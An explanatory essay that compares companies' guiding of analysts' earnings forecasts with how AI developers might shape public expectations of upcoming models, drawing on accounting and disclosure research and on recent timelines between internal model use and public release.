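# How AI developers shape expectations of coming capabilities, and what that does to public foresight

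## How companies guide earnings forecasts, and how AI capabilities become known

Companies listed on a stock exchange often talk down outsiders' forecasts of their profits so that the profit they finally report comes as good news. AI developers could do the same with public expectations of their coming models, through low forecasts, selective previews and the timing of announcements. To judge whether they do, it helps to know how the practice works among listed companies, where researchers have measured it for decades, and how outsiders learn what a new AI model can do.

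### Guidance and the reward for a beat

In the United States, listed companies report their profit every quarter, usually as earnings per share, which is the profit divided by the number of shares. Before each report, analysts, most of whom work for banks and brokerages, publish forecasts of the figure. Data firms gather these forecasts, and investors compare the result with their median or average. A company sees its own orders and costs as they come in, so it has a better idea of the quarter than any analyst. Earnings guidance is what the company tells analysts about its coming profits before it reports them. It can be a published figure, a range, or a hint that the analysts' forecasts look high. Until October 2000, an executive could give a favoured analyst such a hint in private. Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule against telling some analysts and not others, then led companies to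 make most guidance public.

Firms care about analysts' earnings forecasts mainly because investors reward them for meeting or beating those forecasts. Kasznik and McNichols, in *Does Meeting Earnings Expectations Matter?* (2002), found that the market gave a premium to firms that met forecasts, beyond what their earnings alone would justify. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* (2007), measured the premium using 108,764 firm-quarters (one firm in one quarter) between 1987 and mid-2006. Before the accounting scandals that began in 2001, shares in firms that met the last forecast, or beat it by no more than a cent, returned about 2.5 percentage points more over the quarter than shares in firms that missed, after allowing for the earnings news. For firms that beat the forecast by more than a cent, the difference was 7.2 points.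 Missing by a single cent lowered returns about as much as missing by more.

Part of this premium makes sense, since firms that met or beat their forecasts produced more cash the following year. But investors seem not to consider how a forecast became beatable. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (2002) found that the premium survived even where guidance had lowered the forecast earlier in the quarter, which makes the following manoeuvre worthwhile for firms.

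Suppose analysts start the quarter expecting earnings of $1.05 a share, while the firm privately expects $1.00. If the firm keeps quiet and turns out to be right, it misses the forecast by five cents and its share price falls. Instead, it guides analysts down to $0.98 and then reports $1.00. The result is five cents below their first forecast but two cents above their last, and investors treat it as a beat. Researchers call this drop in forecasts, from above the eventual result to just below it, a walk-down.

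The first five cents of this walk-down, from $1.05 to $1.00, correct the analysts' overly optimistic forecast. The last two cents are misleading because they take the forecast below what the firm itself believed. This makes the guidance a lowball forecast, meaning a public forecast set below what the forecaster privately expects. It is also a case of expectations management, which is choosing what to say, show or withhold in order to move others' expectations rather than to inform them. A forecast that merely turns out to be too low is not an example of either.

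Deliberately low guidance and honest guidance look alike afterwards. A firm that expected $1.00 all along leaves a record of $1.05, $0.98 and $1.00, and so does a firm that honestly expected $0.98 and then had a good last fortnight. The data don't include the firm's private expectation, so researchers have had to infer it.

### What the evidence shows

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked at why executives might want to talk forecasts down. Executives who are about to sell shares want the price to be high. During the 1990s, a growing number of US firms barred insiders from trading in the weeks before results came out (80% had such a ban by 1997), so executives' sales became concentrated in the weeks just after. If firms deliberately talk forecasts down, forecasts should be lower relative to results at firms whose insiders then sell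 shares.

They took 53,653 firm-quarters from 1984 to 2001 and split them by whether a firm's officers and directors, taken together, sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the announcement. In the average firm without such net selling, the last forecasts before the announcement proved too low 54% of the time. In the average firm with it, the share was 66%. (Forecasts that the firm met exactly count as too low here, since they too spared it a miss.)

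One innocent explanation is that executives sell after good news. Richardson and his co-authors therefore looked separately at quarters in which analysts' first forecasts had been too high. Profit in those quarters fell short of what analysts had first expected, so good results are less likely to explain the selling. Analysts later cut their forecasts to a level the firm met or beat in 21% of these quarters when no net selling followed, and in 27% when it did.

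Six percentage points is a real difference in a sample of this size, but not an overwhelming one. The 27% also means that even when insiders went on to sell, nearly three-quarters of the quarters that began with too-high forecasts ended with the firm missing its last forecast too, so firms that wanted to beat their forecasts often failed to arrange it or never tried.

The history fits this explanation somewhat better. In every period since 1984, analysts' forecasts started the year too high and fell as the earnings announcement approached. But the typical forecast did not fall below the actual result until the 1990s. It did so about two months before the announcement in 1992–94, and about three months before it from 1995 on. The median final gap was only one cent, but that is enough when narrowly missing a forecast is treated very differently from meeting it. Over the same years, stock options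 became a large part of executives' pay, and in 1991 US regulators began letting executives sell shares as soon as they exercised their options, instead of waiting six months. Richardson and colleagues interpret the walk-down in forecasts as a response to these incentives. However, much else changed in the 1990s, and the researchers could not observe what managers intended or what managers told analysts.

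In *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises* (2002), Dawn Matsumoto found that firms were more likely to avoid falling short of analysts' forecasts if they had many short-term institutional investors, depended heavily on the confidence of customers, workers and suppliers, or had share prices that followed earnings closely. To detect guidance, she estimated what the analysts' forecast should have been from the firm's past earnings and recent share returns, and took a lower forecast as a sign that the firm had guided analysts to lower it. This method is indirect, because analysts may also lower their forecasts after finding bad news themselves. Later studies have still used versions of it because they had no measure closer to the firm's private forecast.

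The main contrary evidence comes from *Trading incentives to meet the analyst forecast* (McVay, Nagar and Tang, 2006). A firm that wants to meet a forecast can lower the forecast, or it can raise its reported profit by adjusting its accruals, the accounting entries for income and costs that have not yet turned into cash. McVay, Nagar and Tang looked for both in 21,952 firm-quarters from the 1990s in which the firm either just met the forecast (matching it or beating it by one cent) or just missed it (by one or two cents). Managers of firms that just met the forecast sold 56% more stock, as a share of their holdings, than managers of firms that just missed. Firms that just met it also showed more signs of downward guidance, but the guidance was no stronger where managers sold more. Their selling was associated with the use of accruals, though only weakly. The sellers in this group appear to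 have raised reported profit rather than lowered the forecast.

This weakens the earlier finding less than it might seem to, because the link between guidance and managers' selling reappeared when McVay and colleagues widened the test to every firm, however large its beat or miss. The results therefore differ only for firms that came within a cent or two of the forecast. This may be because a firm that deliberately talks its forecast down will probably leave itself more than a cent of room. The firm in the example above beat by two cents, so it would not have been in the narrower sample. Both studies support the claim that firms guide forecasts down to levels they can meet, but it is less certain that executives do so in order to sell their own shares.

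### After the scandals

In October 2001 the energy company Enron disclosed accounting errors that led to its collapse. A run of similar cases followed, of which WorldCom's was the largest. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and made knowingly certifying false ones punishable by prison. Many people blamed the frauds on the pressure to meet forecasts, so the aftermath was a natural test of how much the practice of guiding forecasts depended on investors' goodwill.

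Investors became warier. Koh and colleagues compared the years before the scandals with the period from 2003 to mid-2006. The premium for meeting or just beating a forecast fell from 2.5 points to about 0.2, and the premium for larger beats roughly halved, to 3.8 points. The penalty for missing a forecast also shrank. Firms met or narrowly beat forecasts less often than expected from the earlier trend.

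Firms still managed how their earnings compared with forecasts, however. Among firm-quarters that met or beat the forecast, the share that would have fallen short without a favourable use of accruals fell from 47.27% to 42.78%, while the share that would have fallen short without downward guidance rose from 7.98% to 10.85%. Koh and his co-authors suggest that firms replaced one method with the other. This is what one would expect, because the law made doctored accounts far riskier for the people who signed them but did not address gloomy remarks to analysts. The pressure to deliver smooth figures had not gone away. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value for smoother earnings.

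It is uncertain how much guidance increased. In a 2006 working paper, Bartov and Cohen found that expectations management had declined after the Act, along with the manipulation of accruals. Koh and his co-authors relied on an estimate of what analysts would have forecast without guidance, and small changes in such an estimate can substantially alter a figure of 8% or 11%. They also acknowledged that the share bubble had burst shortly before the scandals, and that they could not rule out some other event as the cause of what they saw. Even at the peak, by their estimate, only about one in nine successful quarters depended on downward guidance.

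### Why analysts do not correct for the bias

If a firm beats its guidance quarter after quarter, analysts could add a few cents to that guidance, and occasionally they have. In 1991, several analysts and money managers complained that AST Research, a Californian computer maker, had led them for more than five quarters to expect at least five cents a share less than it earned. The analysts raised their forecasts for the next quarter well above the company's guidance.

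More often, analysts go along with management's guidance. Lin (2012), in a doctoral thesis at Arizona State University, tested whether analysts use public information to correct the predictable part of the error in that guidance. They corrected only some of it, which Lin attributed to their wish to stay on good terms with management. Analysts need companies to return their calls and take their questions at investor conferences, and the business press has reported cases of companies shunning analysts whose forecasts they disliked.

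Many analysts work for banks that also want the company's business, such as the fee for selling its new shares. *Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts* (Feng and McVay, 2010) examined how this prospect affects forecasts, using 4,985 firm-quarters from 1994 to 2005. Analysts normally move their forecasts about 50–80% of the way towards management's figure. For firms that announced a share offering within the following year, they incorporated 27% more of the guidance.

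Giving extra weight to guidance before an offering made analysts' errors 40% larger on average, which is evidence against the explanation that this guidance was better than usual. Among analysts who received the same guidance from the same company, those at investment banks, which could win the work on the offering, relied on it more than independent analysts, whose firms could not. Analysts at the banks that eventually got the work relied on it more than those at rival banks. Some of the winning banks may already have had the company as a client and been trying to keep it, but even then their analysts were trying to please the company.

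Feng and McVay also found that analysts followed guidance too closely whether it was upward or downward. So analysts who want a company's favour don't always forecast low. They follow management's guidance, and management guides them down when beating the forecast would be useful.

Analysts who know their forecast is too low still have paying clients to serve. Philip Berger, Chad Ham and Zachary Kaplan examined how analysts manage this, using data on 8,860 analysts and 7,933 companies over 71 quarters. According to a summary by Washington University in St. Louis, analysts were more likely to cut their forecast for the current quarter than to raise it (19.5% versus 13%), but more likely to raise their share-price targets and forecasts for later periods than to cut them (11.2% versus 9.3%). They were sharing good news through figures that get less attention than the current-quarter forecast.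 Some also wrote in their reports that a company would beat the forecast they had left unchanged, and such predictions outnumbered predictions of a miss by about 30%.

Analysts mostly see the bias and pass the better information to their paying clients. The people misled are readers who have only the published consensus, which several parties have found it convenient to keep low.

### From training run to release

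For AI models, the relevant outsiders are forecasters and policymakers. The forecasters include researchers who publish predictions of AI progress and participants in forecasting tournaments, some of whom are superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in them. The policymakers are legislators, regulators and other officials, along with the staff of government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

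Training a new model can take months, during which the developer's staff test unfinished versions and see their abilities grow. Forecasters rely on the models already on sale and on indirect signs such as chip orders and data centre construction. Policymakers have much the same information, unless the developer briefs them or a law requires it to report.

After training, an AI model is an internal model until its developer releases it to the public. Staff may use it for programming or research for some time. During this period, forecasters depend on leaks and executives' public statements, and officials also depend on private briefings.

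Testing overlaps with this period. The developer scores the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI models, and checks it for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks. The developer sometimes agrees to give government testers and a few outside specialists access at this stage, usually under terms that restrict what they may publish. Some officials can therefore know things about a model that most forecasters do not.

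The developer may then offer a preview before general release, which can be a result, a demonstration or limited access. For most forecasters this is the first direct evidence, but the developer has picked the tasks, and those without access cannot repeat the test. Most policymakers see the same evidence, though a few may also have reports from the government's own testers.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and risks. Forecasters can then try the model and compare its scores with their predictions, and policymakers can commission their own tests. Neither group can see the results that the developer left out of the card, or the next model, which may already be in training.

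## When the comparison with earnings guidance would hold

AI developers see their models' abilities before outsiders do, much as a listed company sees its orders before analysts do. But a developer's forecast is comparable to earnings guidance only if four things are true: developers know more than outsiders, they gain or lose depending on what outsiders expect, outsiders' expectations respond to what developers say and show, and developers' statements differ from their private beliefs in the direction that benefits them.

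### What would confirm or refute each premise

Dated internal records would settle whether developers know more than outsiders, as the comparison assumes. The assumption would hold for the period from January to summer if a developer's internal January predictions about that summer's models were more accurate than outsiders' forecasts from the same month. It would fail if outsiders had done as well. The answer may depend on how far ahead the predictions are made. A developer with a half-trained model has direct evidence about its next release, but for models three years away it may have little more to go on than anyone who follows trends in computing power.

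Developers plausibly have a stake in what people expect of AI, since they raise money, recruit and lobby on the strength of it. Listed companies talk forecasts down because investors reward them for beating a forecast as well as for the profit itself. For the comparison to hold, AI developers would also have to gain from exceeding expectations. Evidence of this would be two models of similar measured ability, where the one that outsiders had expected less of brought its developer more money or customers. If buyers and investors looked only at how good the model was, developers would have no reason to lower expectations for the sake of a surprise, though they could have other reasons, such as avoiding regulation.

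Researchers can test the premise that outsiders respond to developers by comparing forecasts made shortly before and after an announcement. Forecasts that continued the existing trend in benchmark scores would count against the premise. A jump would support it, but would not show that the developer had misled anyone, because a good demonstration should change a sensible forecaster's estimate. Researchers would then need to check whether the jump brought forecasts closer to the eventual result.

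The claim that statements depart from private beliefs is the hardest to test, and the accusation depends on it. If it is false and the rest are true, developers are just well-informed people saying what they think. Confirming it requires evidence of what the developer believed at the time, such as internal forecasts, board papers, emails or testimony under oath. Internal forecasts that matched the public ones would refute it. Spending is weaker evidence, but a developer that publicly predicts modest progress while signing contracts for computing power that only rapid progress could pay for probably expects rapid progress.

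### Where AI differs from earnings

Analysts and companies roughly agree on what earnings per share means, but AI capability has no agreed measure. If a new model does better than expected at programming and worse at reading long documents, it has neither beaten the forecast nor missed it. The developer can choose afterwards which comparison to publicise, so it has less need to lower the forecast beforehand.

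The lack of a clear measure may even remove the reward for beating expectations. Versano and Trueman (2013), in *Expectations Management*, modelled a market in which analysts' forecasts reflect temporary business conditions. When a firm reports solid earnings after analysts have cut their forecasts, investors conclude that it did well in a bad market and must be a good firm, so its shares rise. But if reported earnings are a noisy measure of real earnings, investors also use the forecast to estimate real earnings. Past a certain level of noise, a low forecast lowers that estimate so much that the reward for beating the forecast becomes a penalty. Benchmark scores are a noisy measure of what a model can do, so a developer that has talked its model down may find that people think less of the model when it is released.

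Developers also have no fixed reporting date, so they can hold a model back until it is more impressive, whereas a listed company has to report every quarter, whatever the news. A forecast with no date can hardly be proved wrong, and researchers cannot match each result to the last forecast before it, as they do with earnings. No auditor certifies developers' capability results against a common standard, so developers also have more room than listed companies to shape the result as well as the forecast.

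A statement about a coming model reaches several audiences at once. A high forecast may attract investors and recruits, but may also alarm regulators, spur rivals and lead customers to wait for the next model instead of paying for the current one.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer privately expects its next model to reach level t on some scale of capability, and turns out to be right. Through its statements and demonstrations, it leads the public to expect level b. Each point of public expectation is worth a to the developer in investment, recruits and customers. Each point by which the result beats the expectation is worth s, and each point of shortfall costs s. Each point of expectation also costs r, because it attracts the attention of regulators and rivals. Misleading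 the public costs the developer credibility, and this cost is c(b − t)²/2, so doubling the gap quadruples the damage. Versano and Trueman used the same form for the cost of a biased forecast. The developer's total payoff is:

ab + s(t − b) − rb − c(b − t)²/2

Raising b slightly changes the payoff at a rate of a − s − r − c(b − t). The developer does best where this rate is zero, which gives:

b = t + (a − s − r)/c

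If t = 50, a = 2, s = 3, r = 1 and c = 0.2, the last term is (2 − 3 − 1)/0.2 = −10, so b = 40 and the developer lowballs by ten points. Its payoff is 60, compared with 50 if it had led the public to expect the truth. If a rises to 6, perhaps because the developer needs to raise money, the term becomes +10, so b = 60 and the developer exaggerates by ten points, even though its model and its concern for its credibility haven't changed. At a = 4 the pressures cancel out and the developer tells the truth, although it is no more scrupulous than in the other two cases.

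The value of c affects only the size of the bias. The direction of the bias depends on whether a is larger or smaller than s + r. Outsiders can't observe any of these quantities.

Outsiders can correct for the developer's bias only if they know its direction. Suppose a forecaster knows that the developer shades its statements by ten points, but not which way. If the statements point to a level of 40, the truth could be 50 or 30. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely has no better estimate than 40. One who guesses the wrong direction will be off by 20 points, twice the error from taking the developer at its word.

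If outsiders do know about the understatement, the developer may still be unable to stop. Suppose its loss of credibility depends on what it says, and outsiders add ten points to its figure. If it says 40, they expect 50 and its payoff is 40. If it honestly said 50, they would expect 60 and its payoff would be only 30. The developer therefore keeps understating, even though this deceives nobody.

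Something like this correction has happened in the stock market. In *The Earnings Numbers Game*, Teoh, Yang and Zhang (2008) studied 122,053 firm-quarters from 1984 to 2006 and found that investors stopped rewarding walk-downs after 1995, which they attributed to growing awareness of the practice. They also found firms whose forecasts rose during the quarter to a level the firms then missed. These firms and their insiders bought more of the firms' shares afterwards, which suggests that some managers wanted a low price. Investors did not learn to discount this opposite bias, and kept penalising such misses throughout the period even though the firms' later cash flows were no worse.

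### When the audience is a regulator

Companies have also made themselves look weaker to officials. In the United States, firms that face foreign competition can ask for protection from imports, and low profits help their case when the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, investigates whether imports have hurt them. In *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, Jones (1991) estimated what each firm's accruals would normally have been, given changes in economic conditions. In the year the commission completed its investigation, the firms' actual accruals lowered their reported profits by more than the estimated accruals would have.

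*Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) found the same among European Union firms that had accused foreign exporters of selling at unfairly low prices. Firms raised reported profits by about 1% of assets in the years that investigators used as a baseline and lowered them by about 1% in the years of alleged injury, so their accounts showed a decline of about 2% of assets that business conditions did not explain. The effect was concentrated in cases where the measured injury would determine the size of the tariff. Welker discussed preliminary results in a QSB Insight interview, *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*.

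How firms managed their profits also depended on who else would see the figures. Privately owned firms managed their profits down more than listed firms, which had share prices to protect, and firms that were raising capital held back. Governments review these tariffs after five years to see whether they are helping, and according to Welker, firms then manage their profits up.

AI developers want different things from government than the firms in the trade cases did. A developer that wants less regulation has a reason to seem weaker, while one that wants public money or faster permits for data centres may prefer to seem close to a major advance. A developer that is always raising capital should also feel the pressure that restrained the European firms. The trade cases make it plausible that AI developers would understate their capabilities to officials, but do not suggest that they usually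 would.

Developers can also tell officials one thing and the public another. In Versano and Trueman's model, managers privately lead the analyst to lower the forecast and publish one of their own that is too high, because the high public forecast makes investors less likely to suspect the private guidance. A developer could similarly promote its models in public and play them down in private briefings. Forecasters who saw only the public statements would then adjust their forecasts in the wrong direction.

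### What silence gives away

A developer can also say nothing about one test, or about a whole model. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains why silence should not help a seller. He imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it on the label, but can leave the label off. A buyer who sees no label reasons that a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" to get a better price, and concludes that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

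Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. This holds only if disclosure costs nothing and buyers can tell that he is withholding something.

When those conditions fail, withholding information becomes safer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the better-known one, outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information to withhold. Suppose a seller's box holds from 0 to 100 apples, with every number equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that the seller has counted them. Buyers value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples because the seller may never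 have counted it, so a seller who has counted fewer than that leaves the box unlabelled.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) considers disclosure that is costly, for example because it helps competitors. If labelling a box costs as much as ten apples, only sellers with more than 20 apples will label theirs. Buyers can no longer tell an empty box from one with 15 apples in it.

Both exceptions apply to AI. Outsiders often do not know whether a developer has finished a new model or run a particular test, and a detailed result may show rivals which methods work.

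AI also departs from these models in a more basic way. Grossman's buyers know that the seller wants the box to look full, so they know how to interpret a missing label. But a developer worried about regulation may want its model's hacking skills to look poor, and may stay silent because those skills are good. Proving that a model can do something is also much easier than proving that it cannot, since a failure may only mean that the developer didn't try hard enough to get the best out of it. Because a developer with a weak model has no sure way to prove the weakness, a developer with a strong one can stay quiet and pass for weak.

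### Talk that outsiders cannot check

Much of what developers say about future models cannot be checked at the time. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because "best" is so vague. Economists call such statements cheap talk when nobody can verify them and making them does not lower the speaker's payoff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models of cheap talk and models in which people can withhold information but not lie. The payoff model above falls between these, because the developer can mislead but doing so lowers its payoff.

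Cheap talk can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a well-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can in effect report only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more informative the talk can be.

For example, suppose a model's level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer wants the public's estimate to be ten points above the truth. The developer can credibly convey only whether the level is above or below 30. The public then estimates 15 if it hears "below" and 65 if it hears "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer with a model at exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. Developers below 30 do better by saying "below" and those above 30 by saying "above",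 so the public can believe them. A finer scale would tempt developers to exaggerate, and the public would stop believing them. This may be one reason statements about coming models are so often vague, though a developer that is uncertain would be vague too.

Software companies have long announced products that arrive late or never, known as vaporware. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao examined 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. Lateness doesn't prove deceit, because software projects often take longer than their managers expect. But in *Vaporware, suddenware, and trueware* (2013), Ofek and Turut argued that a firm may announce a product untruthfully to deter a rival from developing the same thing.

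In other conditions, the firm does better to hide a product it is planning, a strategy Ofek and Ergin Turut call suddenware. This happens when the firm forecasts the market well and would gain little from building demand early, presumably because an announcement would then mainly show rivals that the market is worth entering. Suddenware is the closest thing to understatement in this work on announcements, but its purpose is to keep rivals away rather than to beat a forecast.

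Reputation puts some limit on this. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, modeled product announcements as cheap talk by a firm with a reputation to consider, and found that they can reveal something about the product's quality. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed their launch dates and found that announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. Promising too much therefore has a measurable cost, whereas a developer that delivers more than it promised is less likely to face complaints. The payoff model applies the same credibility penalty in both directions, so it probably overstates the penalty for lowballing.

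### Whether competing laboratories could understate

Some commentators object that competition prevents AI developers from understating coming capabilities. A laboratory that seemed to be falling behind would lose funding, staff and attention to its rivals. Developers would also struggle to coordinate on modest forecasts, because as soon as one of them showed what was possible, the others' forecasts would look too low.

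The point about coordination applies only if developers want to hold down expectations of the whole field. A single developer can gain by lowering expectations of its own next model, just as listed companies guide analysts' forecasts down without consulting their competitors. In the payoff model, the developer gains ten points from lowballing, regardless of what its rivals do, provided that a, s, r and c stay the same.

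However, competition may change them. If investors choose between laboratories by comparing what each expects to achieve next, a goes up and developers gain more from exaggerating. A rival's release also limits how low a forecast outsiders will believe. Once one company is selling a model at level 55, few people will expect a leading competitor's next model to reach only 40. Understatement should therefore be easiest for a developer that is well ahead, since it has the slack and no rival's model reveals the understatement. A developer could also promote its long-term prospects to investors while playing down the next release, much as analysts have raised their long-term forecasts while keeping the current quarter's low.

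### Four explanations and the traces they would leave

Deliberate lowballing is only one possible reason that a result differs from a developer's forecast or that outsiders learn late about an ability. The others are promotion, honest error, and withholding information for safety or security.

| Explanation | What the developer privately expects | Pattern in public | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
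| Deliberate lowballing | More than it forecasts | Results repeatedly beat forecasts, especially when a beat pays or new regulation is near | Internal forecasts as low as the public ones |
| Promotion | Less than it forecasts | Products arrive late or disappoint, especially after forecasts made while raising money or recruiting | Internal forecasts as high as the public ones |
| Honest error | What it forecasts | Errors in both directions, or in the same direction as those of forecasters with nothing to gain | Internal forecasts that differ from the public ones in the direction that pays |
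| Withholding for safety or security | Possibly more than outsiders do, but it makes no low forecast | Gaps concentrated on dangerous abilities, with disclosure once defences are ready | Silence about harmless abilities too, or nothing said to officials who could keep the information secret |

A run of forecasts that turn out too low is weaker evidence of deliberate lowballing than it seems. An honest forecaster with an even chance of being too low each time would make five low forecasts in a row about 3% of the time, but only if the errors are independent. A developer that underestimates the pace of progress will repeat the error in every forecast until it changes its view, and so will outsiders who share its assumptions. Comparing the developer's forecasts with those of independent forecasters helps, unless those forecasters took their figures from the developer.

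A cautious forecast can also look like a deliberately low one. A developer that names a level it is 90% sure of reaching should meet or beat that level nine times out of ten. The developer misleads people only if it presents that level as the outcome it most expects.

Promotion is hard to distinguish from sincere optimism. People who work on a technology all day among other enthusiasts may come to believe their own publicity. Their forecasts would then be honest errors, even if they also help raise money.

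Motives can also be mixed. A developer that holds back a model because it is good at hacking may be protecting the public, but announcing the decision also advertises the model's power. To separate the motives, an observer would look at what the developer gave up by holding the model back, and whether it also withheld results that would have made good publicity.

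## How much more developers know than the public

The comparison with earnings guidance depends on AI developers knowing about a capability well before outsiders do. Developers seldom publish their training schedules, but for a few models they have given enough dates to measure the delay, or at least its minimum length.

### From internal use to release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. On 30 November 2022, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. For the next three and a half months, outsiders judged the state of AI from a chatbot weaker than the model OpenAI already had. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI placed the new model around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. Later estimates put GPT-4 lower, though still well ahead of GPT-3.5. Some people had used GPT-4 before its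 release without knowing it. Microsoft confirmed on release day that its Bing chatbot, which it had opened to a limited group in February, ran on the model.

News of OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model came out much sooner. On 19 July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. The contestants had sat the exam a few days earlier. OpenAI did not say how long the model had existed, and it did not expect to release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

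The most complete timeline is for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence after seeing a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already trying it. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at hacking. The general public did not get a model of that class until 9 June, when Axios published *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That model was Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a new model with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

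OpenAI let the public know about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Axios had covered the model's delay by 10 August 2026 in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

The table sets these dates beside those for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

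| Model | Existed inside the developer | Public learned of it | General release | Delay before the public knew | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By mid-July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Nothing comparable for "several months", OpenAI said | Days from the exam; unknown from the model's creation | Several months, on OpenAI's stated plan |
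| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first internal use) | 26 March 2026 (leak); 7 April (announcement) | Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, on 9 June 2026 | 30 days to the leak; 42 to the announcement | 105 days to Fable 5 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned | At least 30 days | No release planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 10 August 2026 | By 10 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Unknown | At least 24 days |

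These delays are measured from different starting points, so they don't show that the delay has shrunk from seven months to one. GPT-4's delay starts at the end of training, Mythos Preview's at first internal use, and Model 2's at the latest date by which the model must have existed. The table also leaves out every model that a developer has never mentioned.

Anthropic knew something about Mythos Preview's abilities before 24 February, because it wrote that early signs during training already pointed to very strong general capabilities. Its staff were worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting colleagues use the model widely. But they established the extent of its hacking skill by testing it, and Anthropic has not said when they did so. The 42 days before the announcement therefore include some time in which Anthropic was still finding out what the model could do.

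However, developers who are only a few weeks ahead of the public can still know much more. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's best model, on attacking flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack less than 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview 72% of the time. The test covered only one layer of the browser's defences, and most of the successes relied on two bugs that have since been fixed. Even so, someone estimating in early March how well AI could attack a browser would have started from a figure near zero. Anthropic's February risk report would not have helped, because it discussed no model stronger than Opus 4.6.

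Once Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos Preview, anyone could read about the model's abilities, but most people could not use it. Secrecy therefore does not explain the wait between announcement and general release, and safety may not be the only reason for it. Understanding AI suggested that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve the model widely. Anthropic was charging partners five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6.

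### Models that stay inside

Employees complained about what AI companies kept to themselves well before Mythos. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, and that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They were in a position to know, but they gave no examples, which left readers with little to check. They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking freely, which may explain the lack of detail.

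Two years later, Anthropic itself disclosed two internal models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2, in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models. For many tasks inside the company, Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5, then the strongest model Anthropic had given to partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

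Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that, according to Anthropic, Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions the company routinely trains and never intends to release. If so, models like this are a normal part of development, and outsiders usually hear nothing about them.

How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi compared two of Anthropic's own measures. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which he took to represent about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second result suggests a larger lead, although scores on that test do not rise steadily from one model to the next, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos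 5. Anthropic judged the improvement smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

The public was also fairly close behind, despite the secrecy around Model 2. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so outside the areas its safeguards blocked, the public's best Claude model was only one noticeable improvement behind the best one Anthropic described. Anthropic volunteered this information and, as thezvi pointed out, much else in the report, some of it alarming.

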